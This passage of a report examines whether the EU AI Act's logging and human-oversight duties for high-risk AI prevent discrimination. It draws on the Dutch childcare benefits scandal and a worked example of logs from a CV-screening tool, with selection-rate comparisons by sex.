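# Traceability and human oversight of high-risk AI in EU law, and whether they prevent discrimination

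## What EU law requires, of whom, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers, checks who qualifies for a public benefit, or assesses people for the police or at a border. Organisations may use such systems only under certain conditions. The systems must automatically record what they do so that someone can later reconstruct what happened (traceability), and people must be able to understand the systems, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them (human oversight). One stated purpose of these conditions is to prevent discrimination.

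The European Commission, the EU executive that proposed the law, explains on its *AI Act* page why the law is needed. People often cannot find out why an AI system produced a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone lost a job or a benefit unfairly.

The Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, when it had no plans for new legislation. The group's voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) listed seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency (which included traceability) and non-discrimination. The legal scholar Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the Commission changed course because of the legal gaps the group had pointed out, demands from civil society, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. It published a draft law in April 2021. During the negotiations,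 the European Parliament said in 2023 that its priorities were for AI systems to be safe, transparent, traceable, non-discriminatory and environmentally friendly, and for people to oversee them to prevent harmful outcomes. This list doesn't explain how traceability, human oversight or non-discrimination would lead to one another.

### A safety law for products

Smuha calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". EU law has long required makers of toys or lifts to meet common safety requirements before selling their products, document that they comply, and put a CE mark on them. The Act does much the same for AI. For most of the sensitive uses it lists, the company checks its own system without an outside inspector. If the system follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal), authorities must presume that the system meets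 the requirements the standard covers.

According to Smuha, the EU made this choice to close gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, especially the rights to non-discrimination and privacy. It also feared that member states would each write their own AI law and split the single market.

Product-safety rules are an awkward fit for discrimination. A flammable toy is flammable in every house, but a tool that ranks CVs may treat men and women alike among one employer's applicants and not among another's, and a lot depends on what the employer does with the ranking. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies the same problem in human oversight: the company that makes a system chooses the oversight measures before it knows the setting, and the Act does not oblige it to work them out beforehand with the organisation that uses the system, which does know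 the setting.

### Which systems, and whose duty

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety check, as certain medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

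A provider may treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that conclusion and register the system. This exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work or their finances. Software that ranks job applicants by suitability is therefore excluded from the exemption. The Commission was required to issue guidelines for less obvious cases by 2 February 2026, but its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still open for comment in July.

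The Act divides duties between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. So a firm that sells CV-ranking software is a provider and the supermarket chain that buys it is a deployer, while a city that builds its own welfare-fraud model is both. The Act also covers foreign companies if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

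Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. In the amended wording that Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, they come to this:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and keeps doing so throughout the system's life.
- Article 10, data: training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
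- Article 11, documentation: before release, the provider draws up a technical file from which authorities can check compliance.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime.
- Article 13, instructions: deployers receive information on the system's accuracy and limits and, "when appropriate", on how well it performs for specific groups.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
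- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of each, and if it goes on learning, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become its new inputs.

Only Article 10 mentions discrimination, and it concerns the data used to develop the system. The logging and oversight requirements cover discrimination indirectly, as a risk to fundamental rights.

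Deployers have their own duties, such as following the instructions and assigning oversight to competent people. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV-ranking tool does not have to do this assessment.

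### What counts as discrimination

The EU's equality directives, not the AI Act, define discrimination. The main ones are Directive 2000/43/EC on racial and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78/EC on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54/EC on sex.

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A tool that takes points off applicants because they are women discriminates directly.

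Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Suppose the tool has no information about anyone's sex, but takes points off for gaps in employment. More women than men have such gaps, because more women interrupt paid work to care for children. The rule is then unlawful unless the employer can justify it.

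Neither definition requires intent, so both can apply to decisions made by software. The directives protect people against discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in jobs, welfare and services, but on grounds of religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only in employment and training. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list of grounds that also includes language, property and political opinion. However, the Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law.

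### Why a human is supposed to help

Corrêa and colleagues reviewed the literature and found three arguments that tie human oversight to fairness. The first is that people can catch and correct a system's biased outputs. The second is that people can be held legally responsible for the result, whereas software has no legal personality, so it cannot pay compensation and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. The third is that people can bring empathy. In their example, an employee misses deadlines after a bereavement. A system with fixed performance metrics flags the employee as underperforming, but a manager who knows the circumstances might offer more time.

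These arguments conflict more than the list suggests. Correcting indirect discrimination requires comparing many cases, while empathy means attending to one. A reviewer who makes exceptions for the applicants whose lives she can most easily imagine could create a new disparity, even if each exception is kind. The argument from responsibility can succeed without any decision becoming fairer, since it only requires someone to hold liable. Corrêa and colleagues worry about who that will be. They argue that the Act contains little on organisational oversight, and that this may leave a disproportionate burden on the individual employee at the end of the chain.

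They conclude that the Act only partly delivers on the three arguments. In their view, oversight becomes a formality when the people assigned to it lack the time to assess an output, the training to question it, or the formal authority to overrule it. More troubling, even people who have all three may be poor at noticing a system's errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

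*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) also distinguishes two positions for the human overseer, according to what happens if that person does nothing. If no rejection letter goes out until a recruiter approves it, the recruiter is a necessary part of each decision. The paper calls this a gate; the usual term is a human in the loop. If the letters go out without approval, but somebody watches the system and can step in, that person is a switch, or a human on the loop. A system that waits for approval may have nearly the same screen as one that allows a short time for a veto, but only the second lets a decision through when the person does not respond.

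For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone who is prepared for the task and can monitor the system and intervene, to an extent that substantially reduces the risk. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on everything does not oversee the decisions, even though each one needs their approval. On Baum and Laux's reading, Article 14 of the AI Act calls for an overseer of this kind (a "switch"). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems on its wording to call instead for a person whose approval is necessary (a "gate") where it restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

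The statute is somewhat less clear-cut than that. Article 14 expressly covers systems that only make recommendations, and with those systems the same recruiter will often both make the decision and oversee the system. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but consider it a risk, because someone who runs a process all day has trouble keeping a critical distance from it. One of their remedies is to have someone at another level of the organisation review the aggregate results.

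### Five links between a log and a remedy

No article of the Act explains step by step how a log and an overseer would keep a tool from disadvantaging women. If the requirements are to reduce discrimination, though, something like this has to happen:

1. The system records the event.
2. Someone can see the pattern across many events.
3. That person recognises the pattern as discriminatory.
4. That person has the authority and the time to act.
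5. The affected person gets redress.

A break early on usually spoils what follows. (Not always. A rejected applicant can win in court although nobody inside the company noticed anything. But she will need evidence from somewhere.)

Recording alone does little against indirect discrimination. In the example of the employment gaps, the log entry for a rejected woman looks just like the entry for a rejected man with the same gap. The pattern appears only when someone compares groups, and comparing ethnic groups requires knowing or estimating people's ethnic origin, which the GDPR treats as specially protected data. The amending law of 2026, whose full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), eases this difficulty slightly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under tight safeguards.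 A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers but makes clear that they have no obligation to look for bias.

Recognising a pattern as discriminatory takes some law as well as statistics, since a disparity may have a justification. The Act has a route to people with that expertise: Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law access to the documentation that companies must keep under the Act. After the 2026 amendment their requests go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product rules, although they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company directly. Training inside companies has become a softer duty. Providers and deployers once had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy; now they must take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any particular level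 in any individual. (The separate demand for competent overseers of high-risk systems survives.)

If someone does recognise unlawful discrimination, it can count as a "serious incident", which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. Whether the deployer's staff can change the outcome for the next applicant depends on how much authority and time their employer has given them.

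Redress comes mostly from outside the Act. The Act lets a person complain to the market surveillance authority and, for many decisions involving Annex III systems, demand an explanation of the system's role. But it contains no rules on compensation, so a victim has to sue under equality law, data protection law or national liability law. The equality directives help claimants by requiring the defendant to prove that there was no discrimination once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume it. The difficulty is obtaining those facts, which depends on the records and on who can see a pattern in them.

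### The dates, and the systems that escape them

The duties for Annex III systems did not start to apply on 2 August 2026, the original date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws to reduce administrative burdens on business, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

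The high-risk rules will now apply to Annex III uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, welfare, policing and borders, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late, member states were late in setting up their authorities, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs. The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and the duties of providers and deployers, so it delays the rules on both logging and human oversight.

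Under Article 111, a less noticed rule, a system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the relevant date for a system is when the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market, and later units of the same unchanged design may go on sale with no additional obligations. A CV-ranking tool that has its first customer in November 2027 could therefore be sold unchanged to new customers in 2029 or 2035, and neither its maker nor the employers who use it would have to meet the Act's logging or oversight duties.

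How often that happens will depend on what counts as a significant change, since few companies go years without changing their software. A recital in the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older system may never have gone through such an assessment, so it is unclear what to measure the change against.

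Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. AI components of the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and asylum have until the end of that year. Private employers and banks with old systems have no fixed deadline, so their applicants and customers have to rely on the equality directives, the GDPR and national law. Until December 2027, anyone affected by a high-risk system can rely only on those laws and the Act's outright bans.

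## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority's benefits office (Toeslagen) pays parents in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards. For years it demanded the money back from tens of thousands of parents, often in full and over trivial errors, and treated many as fraudsters. It also used a self-learning model in which foreign nationality was a risk factor. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and some parents are still waiting for compensation.

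### How the model chose whom to check

The most detailed account of the benefits office's "risk classification model" is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020. The office introduced the model in 2013 to find claims that were probably wrong, and trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Claims that more closely resembled past incorrect claims received higher scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

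The model scored all claims every month, and the 100 with the highest scores went to officials. The office also described a slightly different rule, under which officials in principle checked every claim that scored above 0.8. An official then looked through the details and called the parent or asked for documents, which could delay the payment. The office's director told the regulator that the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments later.

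One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign nationality raised the score, though never enough by itself to produce a high score. The model counted someone with a Dutch and a Turkish passport as Dutch, so it did not penalise dual nationality, contrary to some press accounts.

Nationality is somewhat relevant to who can claim, because foreigners need lawful residence, but the indicator ignored residence status. A German registered in Utrecht, or a Ghanaian with a valid permit, scored as a higher risk than a Dutch neighbour with the same entitlement. The regulator pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with residence status, which the office never used, would have predicted entitlement better and been less intrusive.

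The officials who checked the high-scoring claims could not see which indicators had produced the score. The regulator still held that Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, did not apply to the model's selections, because an official reviewed each one.

### From a missing signature to a ruinous debt

The repayment rule made a check dangerous for parents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the office could reclaim everything and stop future payments over a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution. A parent who received €20,000 and fell €300 short on her own share could owe the full €20,000.

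Poorer families had more to lose, because the state covered up to 96% of their childcare costs, compared with a third for families with high incomes. If the office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking for either. Those parents could no longer repay in instalments. Some lost their homes, and marriages broke down. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

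The office had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, so it had an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right.

### The inquiry and the fines

The Dutch parliament set up a committee of inquiry in July 2020, which published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that December (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). According to the junior ministers who replied for the government, the committee found that many parents had never stood a chance and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law (Staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2020). The committee blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

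The data protection regulator found three violations. The office had kept unneeded data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities. In May 2018, its system still held dual nationalities for 1.4 million people. It had also used the citizenship indicator in the model from March 2016 at the latest until October 2018. Finally, it had used nationality in searches for organised fraud from 2013 to 2019. In 2014, for example, a tip about 120 to 150 people led the office to retrieve the data of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, and its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

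The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021): €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities and €1 million for each of the other two violations, which the regulator also judged discriminatory. The minister accepted the findings.

Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling, but the regulator thought the evidence insufficient to show that the office had distinguished people by race or ethnic origin, on purpose or foreseeably. The distinction between ethnicity and nationality matters in EU law because the directive on racial and ethnic origin does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. The regulator relied instead on the GDPR's requirement that organisations process personal data fairly. Part of Amnesty's evidence is that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". This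 is damning evidence about the officials but weak evidence about the model, since people from the Dutch Caribbean are generally Dutch citizens and the indicator would have counted them as such.

### The model was one cause among several

Uijlenbroek (2020), a former head of the tax authority, told the inquiry in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that many parents got into trouble between 2010 and 2015. The model only came into use in 2013. At 100 claims a month, it would have selected fewer than 7,000 claims by October 2018, whereas 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by mid-2021. The monthly number may have been higher at times, and not everyone who came forward was a victim, but the model is unlikely to account for most of the cases.

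The tax authority also kept a separate fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, which recorded suspicions about some 270,000 people, many of whom had done nothing wrong. The regulator fined the minister another €3.7 million over the blacklist in April 2022.

The statute also contributed to the harm. It required the office to pay first and check later, so any mistake became a debt. It did not clearly specify how much of the benefit a parent who had paid most of her contribution could keep, and the office interpreted it to mean she could keep none. The highest administrative court upheld that interpretation for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount instead.

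People were involved at every stage. They put nationality in the model, checked the claims it selected, searched by hand for Ghanaians and Bulgarians, set the €3,000 threshold and rejected the appeals. The case is no evidence that human involvement prevents harm, because much of the harm came from the people involved.

### Where the chain broke

Under today's rules, the model would very probably be a high-risk AI system, since a public authority used it to help check entitlement to a benefit. Because it profiled people, it could not be exempt. The benefits office would have the duties of a deployer, and also those of a provider if it built the model itself. All five links between a log and a remedy described in the previous section were weak or missing in this case.

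The office had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could not verify the tax authority's statement that the model had used citizenship since 2013. An employee had also deleted the monthly searches by nationality, citing the GDPR. Articles 11 and 12 of the AI Act would require a technical file and automatic logs for the model, but they would not cover the searches, which were ordinary database queries. The GDPR's accountability principle applies to those searches and requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies.

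People outside the tax authority noticed signs of discrimination. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens reports that a nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefit, and that nearly all of those affected were of foreign origin. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. The nursery could see a pattern because it knew the families, whereas an official with one file could not. Nobody needed statistics to find that the model used citizenship, because it was listed on the scorecard. The relevant duties today are the bias check under Article 10 of the AI Act and the fundamental-rights assessment under Article 27. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority had made no such assessment.

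**Recognising discrimination.** The office included citizenship in the scorecard because of what it had found in earlier checks, and dropped it in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. If it had still helped, the office might well have kept it. As late as 2021, the government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Anyone could have read the scorecard without recognising the discrimination. Equality bodies could now ask for the documentation under Article 77, but they would have to know there is something to ask about.

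The officials could already approve a claim that the model had flagged, but they did not know why it had been flagged. Article 14 would now require a system that lets them interpret its output, and Article 26 would require the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Knowing why a claim was flagged might not have helped, because the office ran its own searches by nationality and some officials might have treated "not Dutch" as a reason to investigate.

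Higher levels of the office had plenty of warnings. The national ombudsman called its approach disproportionately harsh in 2017. In early 2018 an employee questioned whether nationality added anything to the fraud analyses, but the office kept retrieving it until February 2019. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not select people for checks by nationality, and the office's director corrected this only in April 2019. In Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the regulator's chair says the tax authority misled the investigation several times. An overseer inside such an organisation would need a good deal of protection, which Article 14 does not provide.

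Under the AI Act, a parent could now demand an explanation of the model's role, but not compensation. In December 2020, the government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. Amnesty International objected that this flat sum did not redress the discrimination itself.

Six years later, the process continues. The government's progress report for the first half of 2026, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), says that officials have completed nearly all the full assessments and are now working on claims for additional damage. The government wants everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. However, the foundation that four in five of these parents choose settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt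 bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid them €30,000 or more. The ministry will not reclaim the money, but the mistake delayed help for the real victims. Better records of what the office did to whom, and why, might have helped the ministry tell the two groups apart.

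The parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) report that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Some affected families also had children taken into care. The government had promised to review all of those files, but *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now.

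### Harms that records and oversight would not have stopped

Working logs and a well-informed overseer could have exposed the citizenship indicator and spared foreign parents the higher chance of being checked. They would not have changed the repayment rule, under which a Dutch mother with a missing signature faced the same debt as a Ghanaian mother. An unbiased model would have selected other families, but the same officials would have applied the same rule to them.

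They also would not have helped the parents who got into trouble before 2013, when there was no model to log. The fraud investigations that began with a tip about a childcare agency did not depend on the model either, although investigators sometimes looked up its scores. The label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" came from a fixed threshold of €3,000, which is too simple to count as an AI system, and the blacklist was a register of suspicions. The AI Act's duties would probably not have applied to either. Parents caught by the repayment rule needed a clearer statute, or a court willing to make its 2019 ruling in 2012.

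## The AI Act's record-keeping duties, applied to a CV-screening tool

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a supermarket chain for jobs as trainee store managers and refrigeration technicians. The chain uses a tool that compares each CV with the job description, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and proposes a shortlist, which a recruiter confirms or changes. A software firm sells the tool under its own name. The tool reads and scores the CVs using a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text), which the firm rents from a third company.

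Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer and the tool is high-risk. We assume that the tool first reaches the market after 2 December 2027, so the record-keeping duties apply to it.

### The technical file and who can see it

Article 11 requires the firm to draw up a technical file before it sells the tool, and Annex IV lists the contents. The file must include the tool's purpose, its version, the outside models it builds on and what it optimises. It must also include dated and signed test reports, the tool's accuracy for the groups of people it will assess, and the measures the firm used to test for "potentially discriminatory impacts". So the firm should have compared the tool's results for women and men before the chain buys it. But that comparison will use the firm's own test CVs, and the file contains nothing about the people who later apply to the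 chain.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined a tool of this kind with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 488 questions for the provider, and argue that a firm that builds its tool on another company's model may lack the information to answer some of them. The maker of a general-purpose model has to give its detailed technical description only to the authorities. Firms that build on the model get a shorter description and have to negotiate for anything more. The firm that provides the screening tool is still legally responsible for all of it, including the model.

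Article 49 requires the firm to enter itself and the tool in an EU database, most of which is public. A public authority that uses such a tool must register too, but a private employer need not. An applicant could therefore learn from the database that the tool exists, but not that the supermarket chain uses it. (The chain has to tell her that itself.)

Article 18 requires the firm to keep the technical file for ten years after the tool goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the firm and the chain to keep logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, which can be as short as six months. Each company has to keep only the logs it controls. If the tool runs on the firm's servers while the recruiter works in the chain's own hiring software, the record of a single rejection may be split between the two companies, and the company that rents out the language model may hold a third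 part.

The national market surveillance authority can demand the technical file and the firm's logs (Article 21). It also has full access to the data the firm used to train and test the tool, and can see the source code if it cannot otherwise determine whether the tool complies (Article 74). Equality bodies can obtain documentation through that authority under Article 77. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

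Applicants have none of these rights. Under the GDPR, a rejected woman can ask for her own data, and she might receive one line of the log. She would also need the other 999 lines to show that the tool puts women at a disadvantage.

### Monitoring, and incidents without a date

Once the tool is in use, Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on how it performs. The chain must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the firm and the authority. The firm must report any serious incident within 15 days of the firm or the chain becoming aware of it (Article 73). If the incident is a breach of fundamental-rights law, the authority then informs the equality body.

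A reporting deadline suits harm that happens at an identifiable moment, such as a machine injuring someone. A discriminatory pattern comes to light only when someone compares outcomes between groups, so a firm that never makes the comparison will have nothing to report. Even if the comparison reveals a disparity, one that results from a neutral rule is a breach only if the employer cannot justify it.

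### What the logs have to make possible

Article 12 of the EU AI Act gives the automatic logs three purposes. They should help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Discrimination comes under the first purpose because it is a risk to fundamental rights.

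Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out wanted people in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Recruitment tools have no such list, so the provider has to work out what to record from its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose, according to AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers. A provider that did not think of sex discrimination as a risk could therefore design a log that is useless for finding it.

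Two draft standards, the European prEN 18229-1 and the international ISO/IEC 24970, would fill in some of the detail. The European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, comes from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and relies on the international one. The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it was operating like the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A tool that has ranked women too low since its release could pass this test.

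Other parts of the draft are more useful against discrimination. It counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person affected doesn't know about it, as rejected applicants usually don't. Under the draft, the provider is also meant to choose what to log by considering the situations in which harm could occur.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the design of the logging system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists three triggers for a log entry in the draft: routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators. Entries should contain timestamps, identifiers of the components involved, details of any errors and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. The draft does not prescribe a format.

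By mid-2026 the international standard had reached its final draft. CEN sent the European one to its members for comment on 28 May 2026 and expects to publish it at the end of May 2027, six months before the duties begin. Firms will get a presumption of compliance only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

### One applicant in the log

A detailed log might contain two entries for each applicant, one from the moment the tool scores the CV and one from the moment the recruiter decides:

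```
ENTRY 1
time             2028-03-14 09:42:17
event            CV scored
vacancy          trainee store manager (600 applicants)
applicant        A-0412
input            CV file A-0412, unchanged since upload
tool version     4.2.1
language model   outside supplier, release of 2028-01-20
instructions     version 17
randomness       0.2
score            71
rank             38 (shortlist: first 30)
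stated reason    Good retail experience, but less evidence
                 of recent leadership.
errors           none

ENTRY 2
time             2028-03-15 16:05:40
event            recruiter decision
recruiter        R-07
CV opened        no
tool's proposal  reject
decision         reject
reason           none given
```

Article 12 does not clearly require the second entry, and neither entry contains the applicant's sex.

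The "instructions" are the text that the model receives along with every CV, and they can change how it treats different groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several language models CVs that were the same except for signs of the candidate's race or sex, and told the models not to discriminate. Without realistic details about the job, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding such details, including a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

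A recruiter could change who gets an interview by pasting a paragraph about company culture into the instructions, even though the version numbers of the tool and the model would stay the same. Without the "instructions" field, nobody could trace the change afterwards.

### Comparing women and men

At the end of the hiring round, the log contains 1,000 pairs of entries. Suppose that 400 of the applicants are women and 600 are men, and that the final shortlist has 40 women and 90 men on it. The selection rates are:

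- women: 40 / 400 = 10%
- men: 90 / 600 = 15%
- ratio: 10% / 15% = 0.67

Women were two-thirds as likely as men to reach the shortlist. If they had been shortlisted at the men's rate, 60 women would have reached it instead of 40.

Chance is a poor explanation for this gap, because a gap of at least five percentage points, in either direction, would occur in fewer than 3% of rounds of this size if selection were unrelated to sex. The ratio is also 0.67 in a small round that shortlists 4 of 40 women and 9 of 60 men, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. EU law has no fixed threshold, so a court has to judge whether the disadvantage is large enough.

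Nor does the ratio show that the tool or the recruiter preferred men. The round had two vacancies, and the figures for each might look like this:

| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee store manager | 15 of 300 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Refrigeration technician | 25 of 100 (25%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| Both | 40 of 400 (10%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |

Women and men did equally well within each vacancy. The overall gap arises because three-quarters of the women applied for the more competitive job, compared with half of the men. Equal totals can also hide a gap in every vacancy. The log therefore needs a field for the vacancy, and the chain should compare applicants for the same job.

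If the gap remains within a vacancy, it could still have several causes. The men may have had more relevant experience, or the tool may have taken points off for career breaks. In the second case, the chain would have to justify the criterion with evidence from outside the logs. The figures are still valuable to a claimant because they may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

All these calculations require sorting the entries by sex. Some employers remove names and sex from CVs, hoping to prevent discrimination. If they also keep no separate record of applicants' sex, the log will show that 130 of 1,000 applicants (13%) were shortlisted, but the employer cannot compare the rates for men and women. The model may still respond to other clues. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added a college affiliation, models favoured candidates with links to historically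 Black colleges. Anonymising CVs can therefore leave an employer unable to see a disparity that the model still produces.

Guessing sex from first names, if the employer has kept them, only partly solves the problem, because wrong guesses mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. If the guess is wrong for one woman in ten and one man in ten, the apparent rates become 10.7% and 14.7%, and the ratio rises to 0.73. Asking applicants is more reliable, and the GDPR does not give data on sex the special protection it gives data on ethnic origin. If the employer does not record origin, the same 1,000 entries cannot show whether applicants of Turkish or Moroccan origin did worse than others.

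### The recruiter's part in the result

Suppose the tool had proposed 52 women and 78 men, 13% of each group, and the recruiter had then replaced 12 of the women with men. The final shortlist would again have 40 women and 90 men, but the recruiter would have caused the gap.

This is quite plausible, given how recent models behave. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how thirteen language models treated male and female candidates. Ten of them favoured women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 percentage points, and two showed no gap. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, favoured men. An employer who finds a disparity against women should therefore not assume that the model produced it, though different instructions or an unusual vacancy could lead a model to favour men.

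The chain would find no problem if the log contained only the tool's proposals. If the log contained only the final shortlist, the chain might blame and replace the tool, even though the recruiter caused the result, and see the same result next year.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It proposes additional fields to record, for example, when a person checked the output, when authority passed between the person and the system, any corrections of mistakes, and who owned the final decision.

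Even a complete record of what the recruiter did may not show what she could have done. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a plain log cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene, because the answer depends on facts outside it: whether the person had the authority to override the system at that moment, and whether there was time to use it. The log would have to include both. (Janssen leaves non-discrimination out of this analysis, because it is a property of many decisions taken together and no single event can establish it.)

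The draft standards would partly help here. ISO/IEC 24970 lists interventions among its triggers for logging, so a recruiter who changes the tool's proposal should leave a trace. That trigger does not cover a recruiter who accepts every proposal without opening a CV. The European draft defines an event more broadly, to include an expected change that does not occur. Under this definition, a firm could log "CV opened: no", as in the sample entry. An auditor who found 500 such lines in a row could tell that nobody was reviewing the proposals.

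### Evidence that disappears after six months

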